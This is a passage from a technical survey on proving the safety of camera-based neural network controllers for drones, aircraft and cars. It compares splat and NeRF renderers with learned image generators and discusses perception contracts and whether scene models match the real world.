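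3. CROWN carries the resulting pixel bounds through the controller to get bounds on the command.
4. The command bounds and the range of states go through the equations of motion, which gives a box of next states.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, pole balancing and a single pendulum, with controllers of six fully connected layers and colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The boxes contained all the sampled states and stayed tight enough to be useful for several steps. Bounding the images for one step at full size took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the pole and 26 for Acrobot. For Acrobot, increasing the image size from 25 by 25 to 100 by 100 pixels multiplied the number of pixels by 16 but the time by only about five.

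The bounds loosened with every step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. They also tended to be looser at higher resolution, but each resolution had its own controller, so the cause could be the images or the controllers. Estornell and colleagues measured looseness as the gap between the box and the nearest sampled state, which may overstate it because samples can miss the extremes. They computed one box per step and expect that splitting, or bounding several steps together, would tighten the bounds.

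These closed-loop guarantees use an explicit image model, but they cover simple games. The scene has to separate into flat pieces whose motion is determined by the state, and nothing may come into view that wasn't in the original cut-outs. Estornell and colleagues say that applying the method to a real vehicle would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

### Bounding the estimator's error instead

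When a vehicle uses its network only to estimate its position, a proof doesn't have to model the images if the estimate's error is bounded. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. The idea goes back to Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, developed the theory and algorithms for learning contracts from a finite set of images. A contract M assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and must satisfy two conditions:

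- Conformance: from every state x in the region of interest, and in every permitted environment, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle is safe if, at every step, its control law receives any estimate in M(x).

The limit on the estimation error can differ from state to state, which makes proofs easier. Suppose a car is s metres from the centre of its lane, and its control law moves it back by half the estimated offset. If the estimate is off by e, the next offset is 0.5·s − 0.5·e. If the error is at most 0.2 + 0.3·|s|, so that the estimate is better near the centre, then the next offset is at most 0.65·|s| + 0.1, and the car settles within 0.29 m of the centre. A single limit for all offsets up to 1.5 m would have to be 0.65 m, the limit at the edge, and would only prove that the car settles within 0.65 m.

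Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, used this for drones that estimate their relative positions by comparing photographs of the ground. Because the errors grow with distance, they round each distance to the nearest power of a fixed number, which makes the steps wider further out. They prove that the drones reach their formation if the estimate and the true distance always round to the same value, since the error then has no effect on the control law. With powers of 1.2, an estimate could be about 9% too high or too low. The proof also assumes that each drone moves exactly to one of the rounded positions, which a real drone would do only approximately.

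### Learning a contract for a landing

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies perception contracts to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 km away. A network finds key points on the runway, and a classical solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. The two environmental variables are ambient light brightness and sun angle.

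The program DaRePC samples states and lighting conditions, runs the real perception code and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes the reachable set under the contract. If that set partly leaves the boxes, the program splits the starting states, removes some lighting conditions and fits a new contract. It stops when the reachable set stays inside the boxes, or when it finds starting states from which the whole set leaves them.

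The fitted contract is statistical. The program needs ln(1000)/(2·0.01²), or about 34,500 samples, to be 99.9% confident that the true share of estimates that satisfy the contract is within 1 percentage point of the measured share. Li, Yang and colleagues used 40,000 samples and aimed for a 90% share. After 12 rounds, the contract contained 92.4% of the samples, and the reachable set stayed inside the boxes.

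All 30 simulated landings under the remaining lighting conditions were safe, though one left the computed reachable set. About 1.4% of the estimates violated the contract, or 14 per landing. The theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, so it doesn't cover any landing with a violation. The results suggest that an occasional bad estimate does little harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

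Eight of ten landings simulated under the excluded conditions failed. Some of these conditions combined ordinary ambient light with a sun angle at which glare hid the runway's key points. The estimator worked well at the same sun angles in dimmer light.

The same program handled a racing drone whose camera images were rendered from a NeRF in simulation. The perception code was so sensitive that the conformance target was only 70%. All 20 test flights inside the accepted range of fog and light succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights outside it failed.

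### Proving that the aircraft converges

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a different property, that the aircraft returns to its intended path and stays near it. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like energy. If V decreases everywhere outside a target region, the system ends up in that region.

For the car in its lane, V can be ½·s², where s is the car's offset from the centre, and the controller can steer back at a speed equal to the estimated offset. If the estimate is off by e, V changes at the rate −s·(s + e). This is negative whenever |s| is larger than |e|, so the car gets as close to the centre as the error allows.

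For the aircraft, the contract must ensure that V falls for every permitted estimate. The program divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN to bound the rate of change of V in each cell. If the bound isn't negative everywhere outside the target region, the program narrows the range of environments and fits a new contract. The program found contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow.

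The target region is within 3.6 m of the reference path, and V must decrease by at least 0.001 per second outside it. Over the 230-second approach, this guarantees a decrease of only 0.23. If the aircraft's orientation is perfect, V is half the squared distance from the path, so the aircraft is guaranteed to get back within 3.6 m before touchdown only if it starts no more than about 3.66 m off. The real aircraft probably converges much faster, but the stated condition doesn't prove it. Conformance is again statistical, and holds only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the samples.

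### A splat renderer in the loop

As Mitra and colleagues explain, a network verifier can't prove a perception contract, because the contract relates the estimate to the vehicle's true state, which isn't an input to the network. An abstract renderer connects the state to the network's input by bounding the images that a cell of camera poses can produce. CROWN then bounds the network's estimates from those images, which limits the error for every pose in the cell. The certified pose estimates for the airplane and truck are therefore small parts of a perception contract, proved for the scene model rather than tested on samples.

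Combining such pieces for a vehicle would require certified cells everywhere the vehicle can go, but the best of the four pose tests covered 70% of its range. The errors would also have to be much smaller, because a tolerance of 35 m at a distance of 174 m would be useless for an aircraft that must stay within 3.6 m of its path.

As of December 2026, no published closed-loop proof appears to use abstract rendering of a splat scene or a NeRF. Li and colleagues listed certifying visual control as future work in 2025, and Akinwande and colleagues still described verifying vision-based systems as a largely open problem in September 2026. One likely reason is the computing time each cell takes. At the airplane test's rate, the 10 cm cube with 0.2° of heading uncertainty would take about a week for each control step, or twelve weeks for twelve steps, even if the reachable set never grew.

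## Whether the scene model matches the real world

Suppose someone does complete a closed-loop proof with a splat renderer. It would show that a modelled vehicle never crashes inside a scene file. Applying it to a real vehicle in the real place takes an argument with three premises about the images:

1. Every image that the renderer produces from a pose in the set lies in the abstract image.
2. For every image in the abstract image, the network's output lies within the verifier's bounds.
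3. The image that the real camera takes from any pose in the set is one that the renderer produces from the set.

The network's output on the real image therefore lies within the bounds. Premises 1 and 2 are theorems, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Premise 3, the scene premise, is a claim about the world, and no proof about a renderer can establish it. Li and colleagues list this premise among their limitations.

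A real image will practically never equal a rendered one, because a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers and sensor noise changes some of them in every shot. The scene premise is therefore false if read literally, but the argument still holds if the real image lies in the abstract image, which usually also contains images the renderer cannot produce. For example, if the renderer gives a pixel values between 0.30 and 0.40 and the computed bounds are 0.25 and 0.50, a real value of 0.45 is still within the bounds.

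This slack is only a side effect of loose bounds, though. With exact bounds, 0.45 would fall outside the abstract image, and the proof would no longer cover the real camera. A tighter abstract image therefore requires the scene model to match the real world more closely.

### How far the pictures are off

Li and colleagues measure the quality of their scenes by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares rendered images with the images used as the reference. It is in decibels, and one can turn it into an error in brightness:

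root-mean-square error = 10^(−PSNR/20)

where full brightness is 1. The splat scene of the airport has a PSNR of 18.83, so its error is 10^(−0.94), or about 11% of full brightness. Converting the other figures gives:

| Scene | Splats: PSNR | Splats: error | NeRF: PSNR | NeRF: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 31.06 | 2.8% | 22.41 | 7.6% |
| Airplane | 28.05 | 4.0% | 22.89 | 7.2% |
| Car | 26.98 | 4.5% | 20.75 | 9.2% |
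| Lego bulldozer | 25.60 | 5.2% | 21.38 | 8.5% |
| Truck | 24.70 | 5.8% | 23.53 | 6.7% |
| Chair | 22.98 | 7.1% | 22.56 | 7.4% |
| Drums | 21.19 | 8.7% | 19.46 | 10.6% |
| Airport | 18.83 | 11.4% | 20.83 | 9.1% |
| Garden | 18.74 | 11.6% | 22.15 | 7.8% |

The garden is the one that Li and colleagues describe as a real-world scene, and its splat version is the worst of the nine. The pine trees, which come out best, are a computer model to begin with, so the 2.8% measures how well the splats copy another program's pictures. (The garden figure probably isn't the best that splats can do, since the blobs here have fixed colours and the NeRF of the same garden does much better.)

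An average like this also doesn't show where the error is. An 11.4% error could mean that every value is off by 11.4%, or that 1.3% of the pixels are completely wrong, black instead of white, and the rest are perfect. At the airport's resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, the second case would be about 335 wrong pixels, which could easily be the edge of a runway.

Errors of this size are certainly large enough to matter to a network in the worst case. An attacker who may change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3%, can fool an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every small photograph, and the pine scene's average error is about that large. But reconstruction errors are not chosen to fool a network, and networks usually withstand much larger accidental errors.

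The scene model usually matches the real world, but not always. Peper and colleagues show an image of a car in a valley to a network that estimates the car's position on a track 1.8 units long. On the clean image, the estimate is off by 0.01. After they add random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of full brightness, it is off by 0.25, or 14% of the track. This is only one image and one network, and real differences from the scene model, such as a blurred tree, are not random noise. Still, an error that large seems hard to ignore in a proof about an aircraft.

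### What a scene file leaves out

The figures above are for viewpoints that have a reference image, and the error can be larger elsewhere. Xu and colleagues explain that hidden surfaces, too few photographs and colours that change with the viewing direction leave parts of a splat scene poorly determined, so a scene can match its own photographs well and still be wrong from a new position. Fitting the scene several times and getting similar results doesn't prove that the scene is accurate, because all the fits can share the same colour bias.

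This is a particular problem for safety proofs, because people tend to photograph a place from the normal route, while a proof has to cover every position the vehicle might stray to. In the London proof, the drone could end up 6 m to either side of its starting line. A scene model fitted to photographs from the middle of the street would be least reliable near those limits.

A scene file also records only one moment. In the landing simulations with perception contracts, sun glare was among the conditions that the program had to exclude. A splat scene fitted to photographs from an overcast morning contains no glare, so a proof in that scene would not cover it. The proof would also not cover snow or moving objects, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, if they were absent when the photographs were taken.

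All the renderers so far assume an ideal pinhole camera, but a real lens makes straight lines look curved. If it displaces points at the edge of a 200-pixel-wide image by 1% of their distance from the centre, they move by one pixel. Real cameras also take time to collect light, so motion blurs the image. If a drone turns at 57° per second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a camera with a focal length of 250 pixel widths smears every point over 2.5 pixels.

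Some of these effects are easy to handle, but weather and pedestrians are difficult. Lens distortion follows a formula, so the renderer can include it, or software can undo it before the image reaches the network. If the camera is mounted 0.1° askew, verifying a slightly larger set of poses covers the error.

### Allowing for error in every pixel

The simplest way to handle a mismatch between the scene model and the real world is to widen the abstract image. If the real value of a colour channel never differs from the rendered value by more than ε, lowering every lower bound by ε and raising every upper bound by ε gives an abstract image that contains the real one. The network verifier can then run on it unchanged.

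Widening each channel by 2ε increases a pixel's gap by up to 2·√3·ε. With ε set to each scene's average error, this limit is 0.10 for the pine scene and 0.40 for the airport scene, nearly double the airport's sampled mean gap of 0.22.

Even that allowance would be too small, because ε has to cover the largest error, not the average one. As with the ball of pixel noise, a single misplaced sharp edge can push ε close to 1, which is too large to rule anything out.

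Giving each pixel its own ε, large along uncertain edges and small in the sky, would be less wasteful. Xu and colleagues predict error limits that vary by pixel in this way, but a verifier would struggle to use them because they limit the average error over the three colour channels. If the limit is 0.05, the three errors could add up to 0.15, all of it in the red channel, so each channel needs an allowance of 0.15.

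The bigger obstacle is that the limits hold for only 90% of pixels, which leaves an average of 250 pixels outside their limits in a 50 by 50 image. Xu and colleagues make clear that this average is taken over many views, so nine views could have every pixel within its limit while a vehicle at a tenth viewpoint receives an image with every pixel outside. They mention another method, VSCP, that covers a chosen share of a view's pixels with a chosen probability. This is closer to what a proof needs, but it assumes that new views resemble the ones used for calibration, and a vehicle that has strayed off its route breaks that assumption.

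### Rendering a range of scenes

Another repair is to give the scene's own colours, positions or opacities a range. Li and colleagues tried this with the hue and saturation of all the colours in three NeRF scenes, and with the position and opacity of some trees in the pine-tree splat scene:

| Scene | What varies | Range | Mean gap: computed | Mean gap: sampled | Maximum gap: computed | Maximum gap: sampled |
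|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | hue | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| Lego bulldozer | saturation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| Chair | hue | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Chair | saturation | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Drums | hue | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Drums | saturation | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Pine trees | position | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
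| Pine trees | position | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| Pine trees | opacity | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Pine trees | opacity | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.23 |

For the bulldozer and the drums, the bounds are nearly as tight as the samples. This makes sense because only the colours vary, so the blending weights are fixed and each pixel is a weighted sum of colours. Varying position or opacity also changes the weights, and the computed gap is then 1.6 to 2.5 times the sampled one.

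A range of hues and saturations is a reasonable way to cover a camera that shifts all colours slightly, but a poor model of changing outdoor light. When the sun moves, shadows move too, so some surfaces darken while others brighten. A set that allowed every blob its own brightness would cover this, but it would also include a vast number of lighting patterns that the sun cannot produce. Li and colleagues also varied only one property at a time. Outdoors, several properties change at once while the camera moves, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells.

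Someone also has to choose the ranges. They could come from a splat model that estimates its own uncertainty, such as the one in *Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control* (2026). Its 95% intervals came about 17 times closer to covering 95% of cases than those of a simpler stand-in, and the method increased training time by only 1.6%. But these are statistical intervals rather than guaranteed bounds, and the paper leaves to future work moving scenes and scenes with few photographs, where a verifier would need the ranges most.

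Varying the scene's parameters over a range doesn't account for an object that is missing from the scene file. An engineer could add the blobs of a pedestrian and let their opacity run from zero to full, so that the set contains both the empty road and the occupied one. But the set would also contain every half-transparent pedestrian, and a single abstract image would have to cover views where the car should brake and views where it shouldn't. Separate proofs for the empty road and the occupied road would work better. Either approach covers only the objects that the engineer thought to include.

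### Comparing commands instead of pixels

The rendered image may not need to match the real one as long as the controller gives nearly the same command for both, because the vehicle responds only to the command. Geng and colleagues use this as the training goal for their learned camera. They cover one patch of an image at a time, record how much the brake command changes, and give the most weight to the pixels that affect the command most. They also penalise any difference between the commands for the real and generated images.

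The same idea allows a much weaker assumption about the scene model, namely that from every pose in the set, the controller's commands for the real and rendered images differ by at most δ. The verifier then widens the command bounds by δ and leaves the pixel bounds unchanged.

In the braking car example from the background section, the command is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the next speed is between 5.445 and 6.05. If δ is 0.03, the command is between 0.37 and 0.53 and the next speed is between 5.415 and 6.074, a range about 9% wider, no matter how wrong the sky is. This seems to add far less width than a pixel allowance would, though the extra width accumulates over the steps.

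The difficulty is finding δ. Training like Geng and colleagues' reduces the average difference between commands, and a safety proof needs the largest one. Comparing commands at 1,000 poses gives no guarantee about the poses in between, where an edge might cross a pixel that the controller cares about. And δ belongs to one controller, so retraining the network means measuring again. (In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the "real" images came from a driving simulator and from simple games. Their comparison never reaches a physical camera.)

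### Checking the model in the field

Without a proof that the scene model matches the real world, engineers have to measure how closely it does. Suppose an engineer takes 3,000 photographs at independently chosen poses and finds that the commands for the photographs and the renderings never differ by more than δ. Then, with 95% confidence, the commands differ by more than δ at fewer than one pose in 1,000. A drone's camera takes about 30 images a second, so one violation in 1,000 images would mean one every 33 seconds on average. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the vehicle handles an occasional bad command, which the verification doesn't cover.

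Peper and colleagues build a guarantee that allows for such errors from the start, using only the errors of the position estimates. Their method has three stages:

1. Divide the possible states into tiles, collect position estimates in each, and compute a lower and an upper limit on how often each size of error occurs there.
2. Use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of an event in a random process, to find the lowest chance of success that these limits allow.
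3. Collect new data in the place where the vehicle will operate, and calculate how probable it is that the error frequencies there lie within the limits.

The result is a statement with two probabilities, for example 70% confidence that the vehicle succeeds at least 69% of the time. Raising the confidence lowers the guaranteed success rate, because wider limits in the first stage make a new place more likely to fit them but also allow worse errors.

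Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a point in a 12 by 12 square using noisy estimates of where that point was. In four environments like the original, the confidence that the limits still held was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten where they had shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, the confidence was zero, and the agent's real success rate had dropped to between 2.5% and 50.5%. So the check caught these large shifts. The researchers left out smaller shifts, which are harder cases, because they couldn't clearly classify those environments.

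The confidence figure is also weaker than it looks. It is the median over all tiles, because tiles with little data would lower the minimum. With a median of 0.7, the limits could still fail badly in nearly half of the tiles, and the vehicle may spend most of its time in those.

In the camera-based test, a car using the position estimator mentioned earlier has to climb out of a valley. Peper and colleagues proved a 99.9% chance of success from two states, but in both, the car is already moving uphill at or near top speed and is only a few steps from the goal.

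An object detector may work well at one end of a tile and badly at the other, so a single detection frequency per tile can be too optimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate how the detection rate changes within each tile, widen the limits accordingly, and prove that the resulting model errs on the safe side with high probability. They point out that earlier models come with no proof of being cautious enough about a detector in the physical world. Their own tests use an artificial detector and a driving simulator, so they have not tested the method with physical cameras either.

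None of this validates a splat scene directly. Peper and colleagues mention NeRFs and splats as promising models for future work but call their soundness an open question. Li and colleagues don't resolve it, because they compare abstract images with sampled renderings and never check whether the abstract images contain real photographs.

### How well simulations have predicted reality

To justify proofs in synthetic scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which Fremont and colleagues reran simulated test cases with a real car. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

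Simulation is a good way to find bugs, since more than half of the simulated failures also happened on the track. The 93.3% figure matters more for a safety proof and is less reassuring, because it means about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track. A proof would not lower this rate, because it covers more runs of the model but does not make the model more accurate.

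Splat-based simulators are newer, and the most detailed comparison of one with reality uses a robot arm. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a workspace with a phone and fitted a splat scene to it. They measured how often each controller, trained only on real data, succeeded on the real arm and in the simulator. The tasks were packing a soft toy into a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block into place.

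The phone and the robot's cameras record colours differently, so they also fitted a formula that converts the scene's colours to those of the robot's cameras. They then repeated the comparison without this correction, without the fitted physics, and in IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator. These are the correlations between simulated and real success rates, where 1 is perfect:

| Simulator | Toy | Rope | T-block |
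|---|---|---|---|
| Splats, with both corrections | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Splats, without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Splats, without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The complete simulator does very well, but leaving out the colour correction cuts the correlation for the T-block from 0.915 to 0.529, even though no shape or position changes. The robot saw the same scene in slightly different colours and pushed the block differently. The same omission affected the toy-packing controllers much less, which supports testing a scene with the particular controller that will use it. The T-block result is also encouraging for rendering a range of scenes, because such a range can cover a colour shift across the whole image.

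A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is a much weaker condition than the scene premise. It means that the better controllers in the simulator are also the better ones in reality. The correlation would be just as high if every controller succeeded 10 percentage points more often in the simulator, or if the simulated and real failures happened from different starting positions. The samples are also small, at 16 to 27 trials per controller. Even 16 successes in 16 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

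The tools are less mature for cars. *REAP* (2026), which trains a parking controller in a splat simulator, reports that simulators combining realistic images with realistic physics are still lacking for autonomous vehicles. Established driving simulators use hand-built 3D models that look noticeably different from real streets.

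## Renderers and learned generators compared on fidelity, soundness and cost

A proof that uses a learned generator also needs the scene premise, because it covers the real camera only if the network can produce the images that camera takes. Even so, researchers have taken closed-loop proofs much further with generators than with splats. Most of that work grew out of one example, an aircraft taxiing down a runway.

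### A neural network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set out to prove that a light aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s stays on the runway and settles near the centreline. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network that estimates two numbers: the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A control law then sets the steering angle:

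φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

An aircraft that is 3 m off to one side and points 2° further out therefore steers back by 3.1°.

For training data, Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator along a 200 m stretch of one runway, at random positions up to 11 m from the centreline and random headings up to 30° off the runway's direction. They cropped each image, converted it to grey and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, the size that the estimating network takes.

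The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are numbers with no assigned meaning. The latents are necessary because p and θ alone don't determine the image. The centreline is dashed, and whether a dash is in view depends on the aircraft's distance down the runway, which is not part of the state.

Katz and colleagues first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs an image generator with a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator takes an image and its state and outputs the probability D that the image came from the training data. It learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to minimize log(1 − D) for its own images. This value falls from −0.11 for an obvious fake with D = 0.1 to −2.30 for a convincing one with D = 0.9. Most verifiers of the time could not handle the generator's layers, so the researchers trained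 a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its images.

Joining the small generator to the estimator and the control law gives a network with four inputs and one output, the steering angle. The image is one of its inner layers. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid of cells, each 17 cm by 0.47°. For every cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latents. The program then computes a box of possible next states and counts every cell that the box touches as reachable.

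The modelled aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and never leaves it. (The undecided states on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Many of these are probably real failures, because the aircraft has no time to turn.)

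### Measuring what the generator misses

Katz and colleagues also wanted to know how many real images the generator cannot produce. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the nearest image the generator can produce. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so a distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changes from white to black or that all 128 pixels change by about 9% each. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of their nearest generated image.

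The metric exposed one bad generator. The researchers had trained the small network in two ways, and the version trained directly against the discriminator seemed to produce only images from between the dashes. This is called mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few images that fool the discriminator. A proof using that network could be valid and still cover no image with a dash in it. They therefore used the version that copies the larger generator. That version's worst error was an edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

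Recall can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as rain or another time of day. The generator was trained on latents between −1 and 1 but often drew artefacts near those limits, so Katz and colleagues restricted both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof. This removed 36% of the possible combinations but hardly changed recall.

### Keeping the link between state and command

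The reachable sets in this method are looser than they need to be because the program bounds the steering angle separately from the heading, another instance of the dependency problem. With a perfect estimator, the computed bounds would allow the heading one second later to vary by 0.80° over a cell, although it actually varies by only 0.39°.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak keep the link between heading and steering angle by putting the vehicle's motion into the same calculation as the network. They also unroll the loop, chaining two or three copies of generator, controller and motion into one large network and rounding to whole cells only at the end. Starting from a single cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, compared with 40 when the motion was included and 25 when two steps were unrolled.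 The final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 and then 240.

The second test is a car approaching a stopped vehicle in a driving simulator, with 32 by 32 pixel images. Each cell spans 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed, and the controller updates its braking 20 times a second. Checking one step at a time could not prove any state safe, even with the car 60 m away and almost stationary. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm per step, but if that takes it across a cell boundary, the method counts the whole next cell as reachable. The modelled car can then move forward by a full cell at every step until it hits the stopped vehicle.

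Unrolling two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulation found a crash in another 3,463, leaving 3,868 undecided. Running the controller at 10 Hz instead of 20 Hz cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moves further between roundings, though the slower controller is slightly worse at braking.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied the extreme case, a taxiing aircraft that adjusts its steering continuously. For each cell, they fit a linear formula to the network's commands over a region that the aircraft should stay inside for a short time, then add enough noise to cover the network's largest deviation from the formula. Standard tools for differential equations can then compute where the aircraft may go. If it could leave the region, the program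 enlarges the region and repeats the calculation. Rounding to cells, not the generator, causes the difficulty with fast control, so a splat renderer in the same kind of loop would face it too.

### Dropping the latents, or giving them a meaning

The latents also loosen the bounds, because a verifier has to allow for every value they could take, and nobody can say which real conditions those values represent. Geng and colleagues removed the latents in December 2025. Their deterministic world model, a network that predicts what a sensor will observe, produces exactly one image per state.

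On the braking car and three simple games, the bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times wider with a GAN than with the model without latents. For the pole-balancing game, the average width was 0.963 with the GAN and 0.014 without latents. The tasks partly explain this difference. In the games, the state determines the picture completely, so the latents had no real variation to represent.

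Geng and colleagues also found that lower image error doesn't guarantee better commands. They trained one version of the model only to match the images and another to match the controller's reactions as well. In a game where a car climbs out of a valley, the image-only version had a slightly lower image error (a mean squared error of 0.0023 versus 0.0029), but its average command error was 0.248 versus 0.018. The car's path deviated from the real one by 3.05% of the state range, versus 0.07% for the other version. Giving the commands 1,000 times their usual weight in training made the image error several times larger, hardly improved the commands, and fitted the model to one particular controller instead of the camera.

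Akinwande and colleagues took the opposite approach in September 2026, with a stochastic world model that keeps a latent but ties it to a physical quantity, the sun's elevation, from 0° to 90°. The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent changes its appearance by rescaling and shifting the network's internal features. The model for colour images has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on 150 simulated drives, each with a different sun elevation.

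With Cai and colleagues' greyscale GAN at 20 Hz, their combined procedure decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in 3,464. Most of these crashes are unavoidable, because even full braking cannot prevent a crash in about 32% of the grid. Full braking slows the car by 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. With their own world model for colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498. Nearly all of the other 1,825 were still waiting for analysis.

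### The comparison in figures

The table compares these generators with the triangle meshes of Habeeb and colleagues and the splats of Li and colleagues. Image error is the root-mean-square difference from reference images, as a share of full brightness.

| Camera model | Verified by | Image error | What can vary | Image size | Time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, taxiing | Cai and colleagues | 4.1% | position, heading, 2 latents | 8 × 16, grey | 11 s for one step, 14.5 min for two |
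| GAN, braking | Akinwande and colleagues | 18.6% | distance, 4 latents | 32 × 32, grey | 6.3 min for the whole drive |
| Deterministic world model | Geng and colleagues | 2.8–8.9% | 2 state variables | 96 × 96, grey | 0.7 s for 20 steps |
| Stochastic world model, braking | Akinwande and colleagues | 11.8% | distance, speed, sun height | 32 × 32, colour | 4 min for the whole drive |
| Triangle mesh, London | Habeeb and colleagues | not measured | 3 position coordinates | 49 × 49, colour | 12 min for one step |
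| Splats | Li and colleagues | 2.8–11.6% | position, rotation | up to 200 × 200, colour | 2 min at 49 × 49 and 10 min at 200 × 200, for one image |

The tasks and hardware vary between rows, so only very large differences in the results are meaningful. No published study appears to test a renderer and a generator on the same task with the same controller.

### Fidelity

A generator learns a direct mapping from state to pixels, while a renderer gets that mapping from the pinhole formula. A splat scene or a NeRF learns where things are and what colour they are.

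The taxiing GAN's 10,000 training images amount to a grid of 100 positions by 100 headings. Covering all six coordinates of a camera pose at the same density would take a trillion images. A splat scene needs far fewer photographs, because every photograph of a tree helps to fix that tree's position, and the projection formula then gives its place in every other view.

Renderers and learned generators also differ between training views. If an obstacle's edge is in column 10 in one training image and column 14 in the next, it must be in column 12 somewhere between the two camera positions. A renderer places it there, while a generator may fade out one edge as it fades in the other. Akinwande and colleagues found a related fault in the braking GANs, which get the average brightness right but lose the structure of the scene. The colour GAN scored 0.49 for structural similarity, where 1 is perfect,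 and their own model scored 0.82.

Neither splat scenes nor learned generators are reliable outside the range of their training views. A splat scene still shows known surfaces in the right places, but can be badly wrong about surfaces that no photograph captured. The taxiing GAN would produce an image for an aircraft 15 m from the centreline, but its training data stop at 11 m, so the image might be wrong.

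Learned generators currently handle lighting better than renderers, because a splat scene or a NeRF keeps the lighting in its source photographs. One proof with Akinwande and colleagues' model covers every height of the sun, though the model's treatment of light is simple. For a fixed state, each colour value is an increasing function of a quadratic in the sun's height, so it can change direction at most once as the sun climbs. The model can therefore show a patch of road falling into shadow and coming out again once, but not twice, as would happen if the shadows of two posts crossed it. It also has no rain or fog.

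Renderers handle moving objects better than learned generators do. Li and colleagues shifted two trees in a splat scene by up to 1 m and computed bounds that account for the changes in what the trees hide. They only had to give a range to the positions of the trees' Gaussians. A generator would need training images with the trees in many places, and another input to represent the shift.

### Soundness

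Both kinds of proof hold only for their own model, but they differ in how an engineer could discover that the model is wrong.

An engineer can check a scene file by measuring the distance between two buildings and comparing it with a map, or by placing the virtual camera straight above the street, where no vehicle will ever be, and looking for missing or misplaced objects. If a tree is 2 m too far to the left, someone can move it. A learned generator has no group of weights that corresponds to the tree, so the error can't be located and corrected in the same way. An engineer can look at sample images, but a missing dash in the markings is easy to overlook when every picture looks like a plausible runway.

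A proof about a learned generator can leave out most of the generator's images if it restricts the latents to a narrow range. The longer version of Cai and colleagues' *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the braking GAN's four latents as draws from a standard normal distribution, but the proof allows each latent to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw lands in that range with a probability of 0.8%, and all four do so about four times in a billion. If the list describes how the network was trained, the proof covers practically one image per distance instead of the variation that the latents were supposed to supply.

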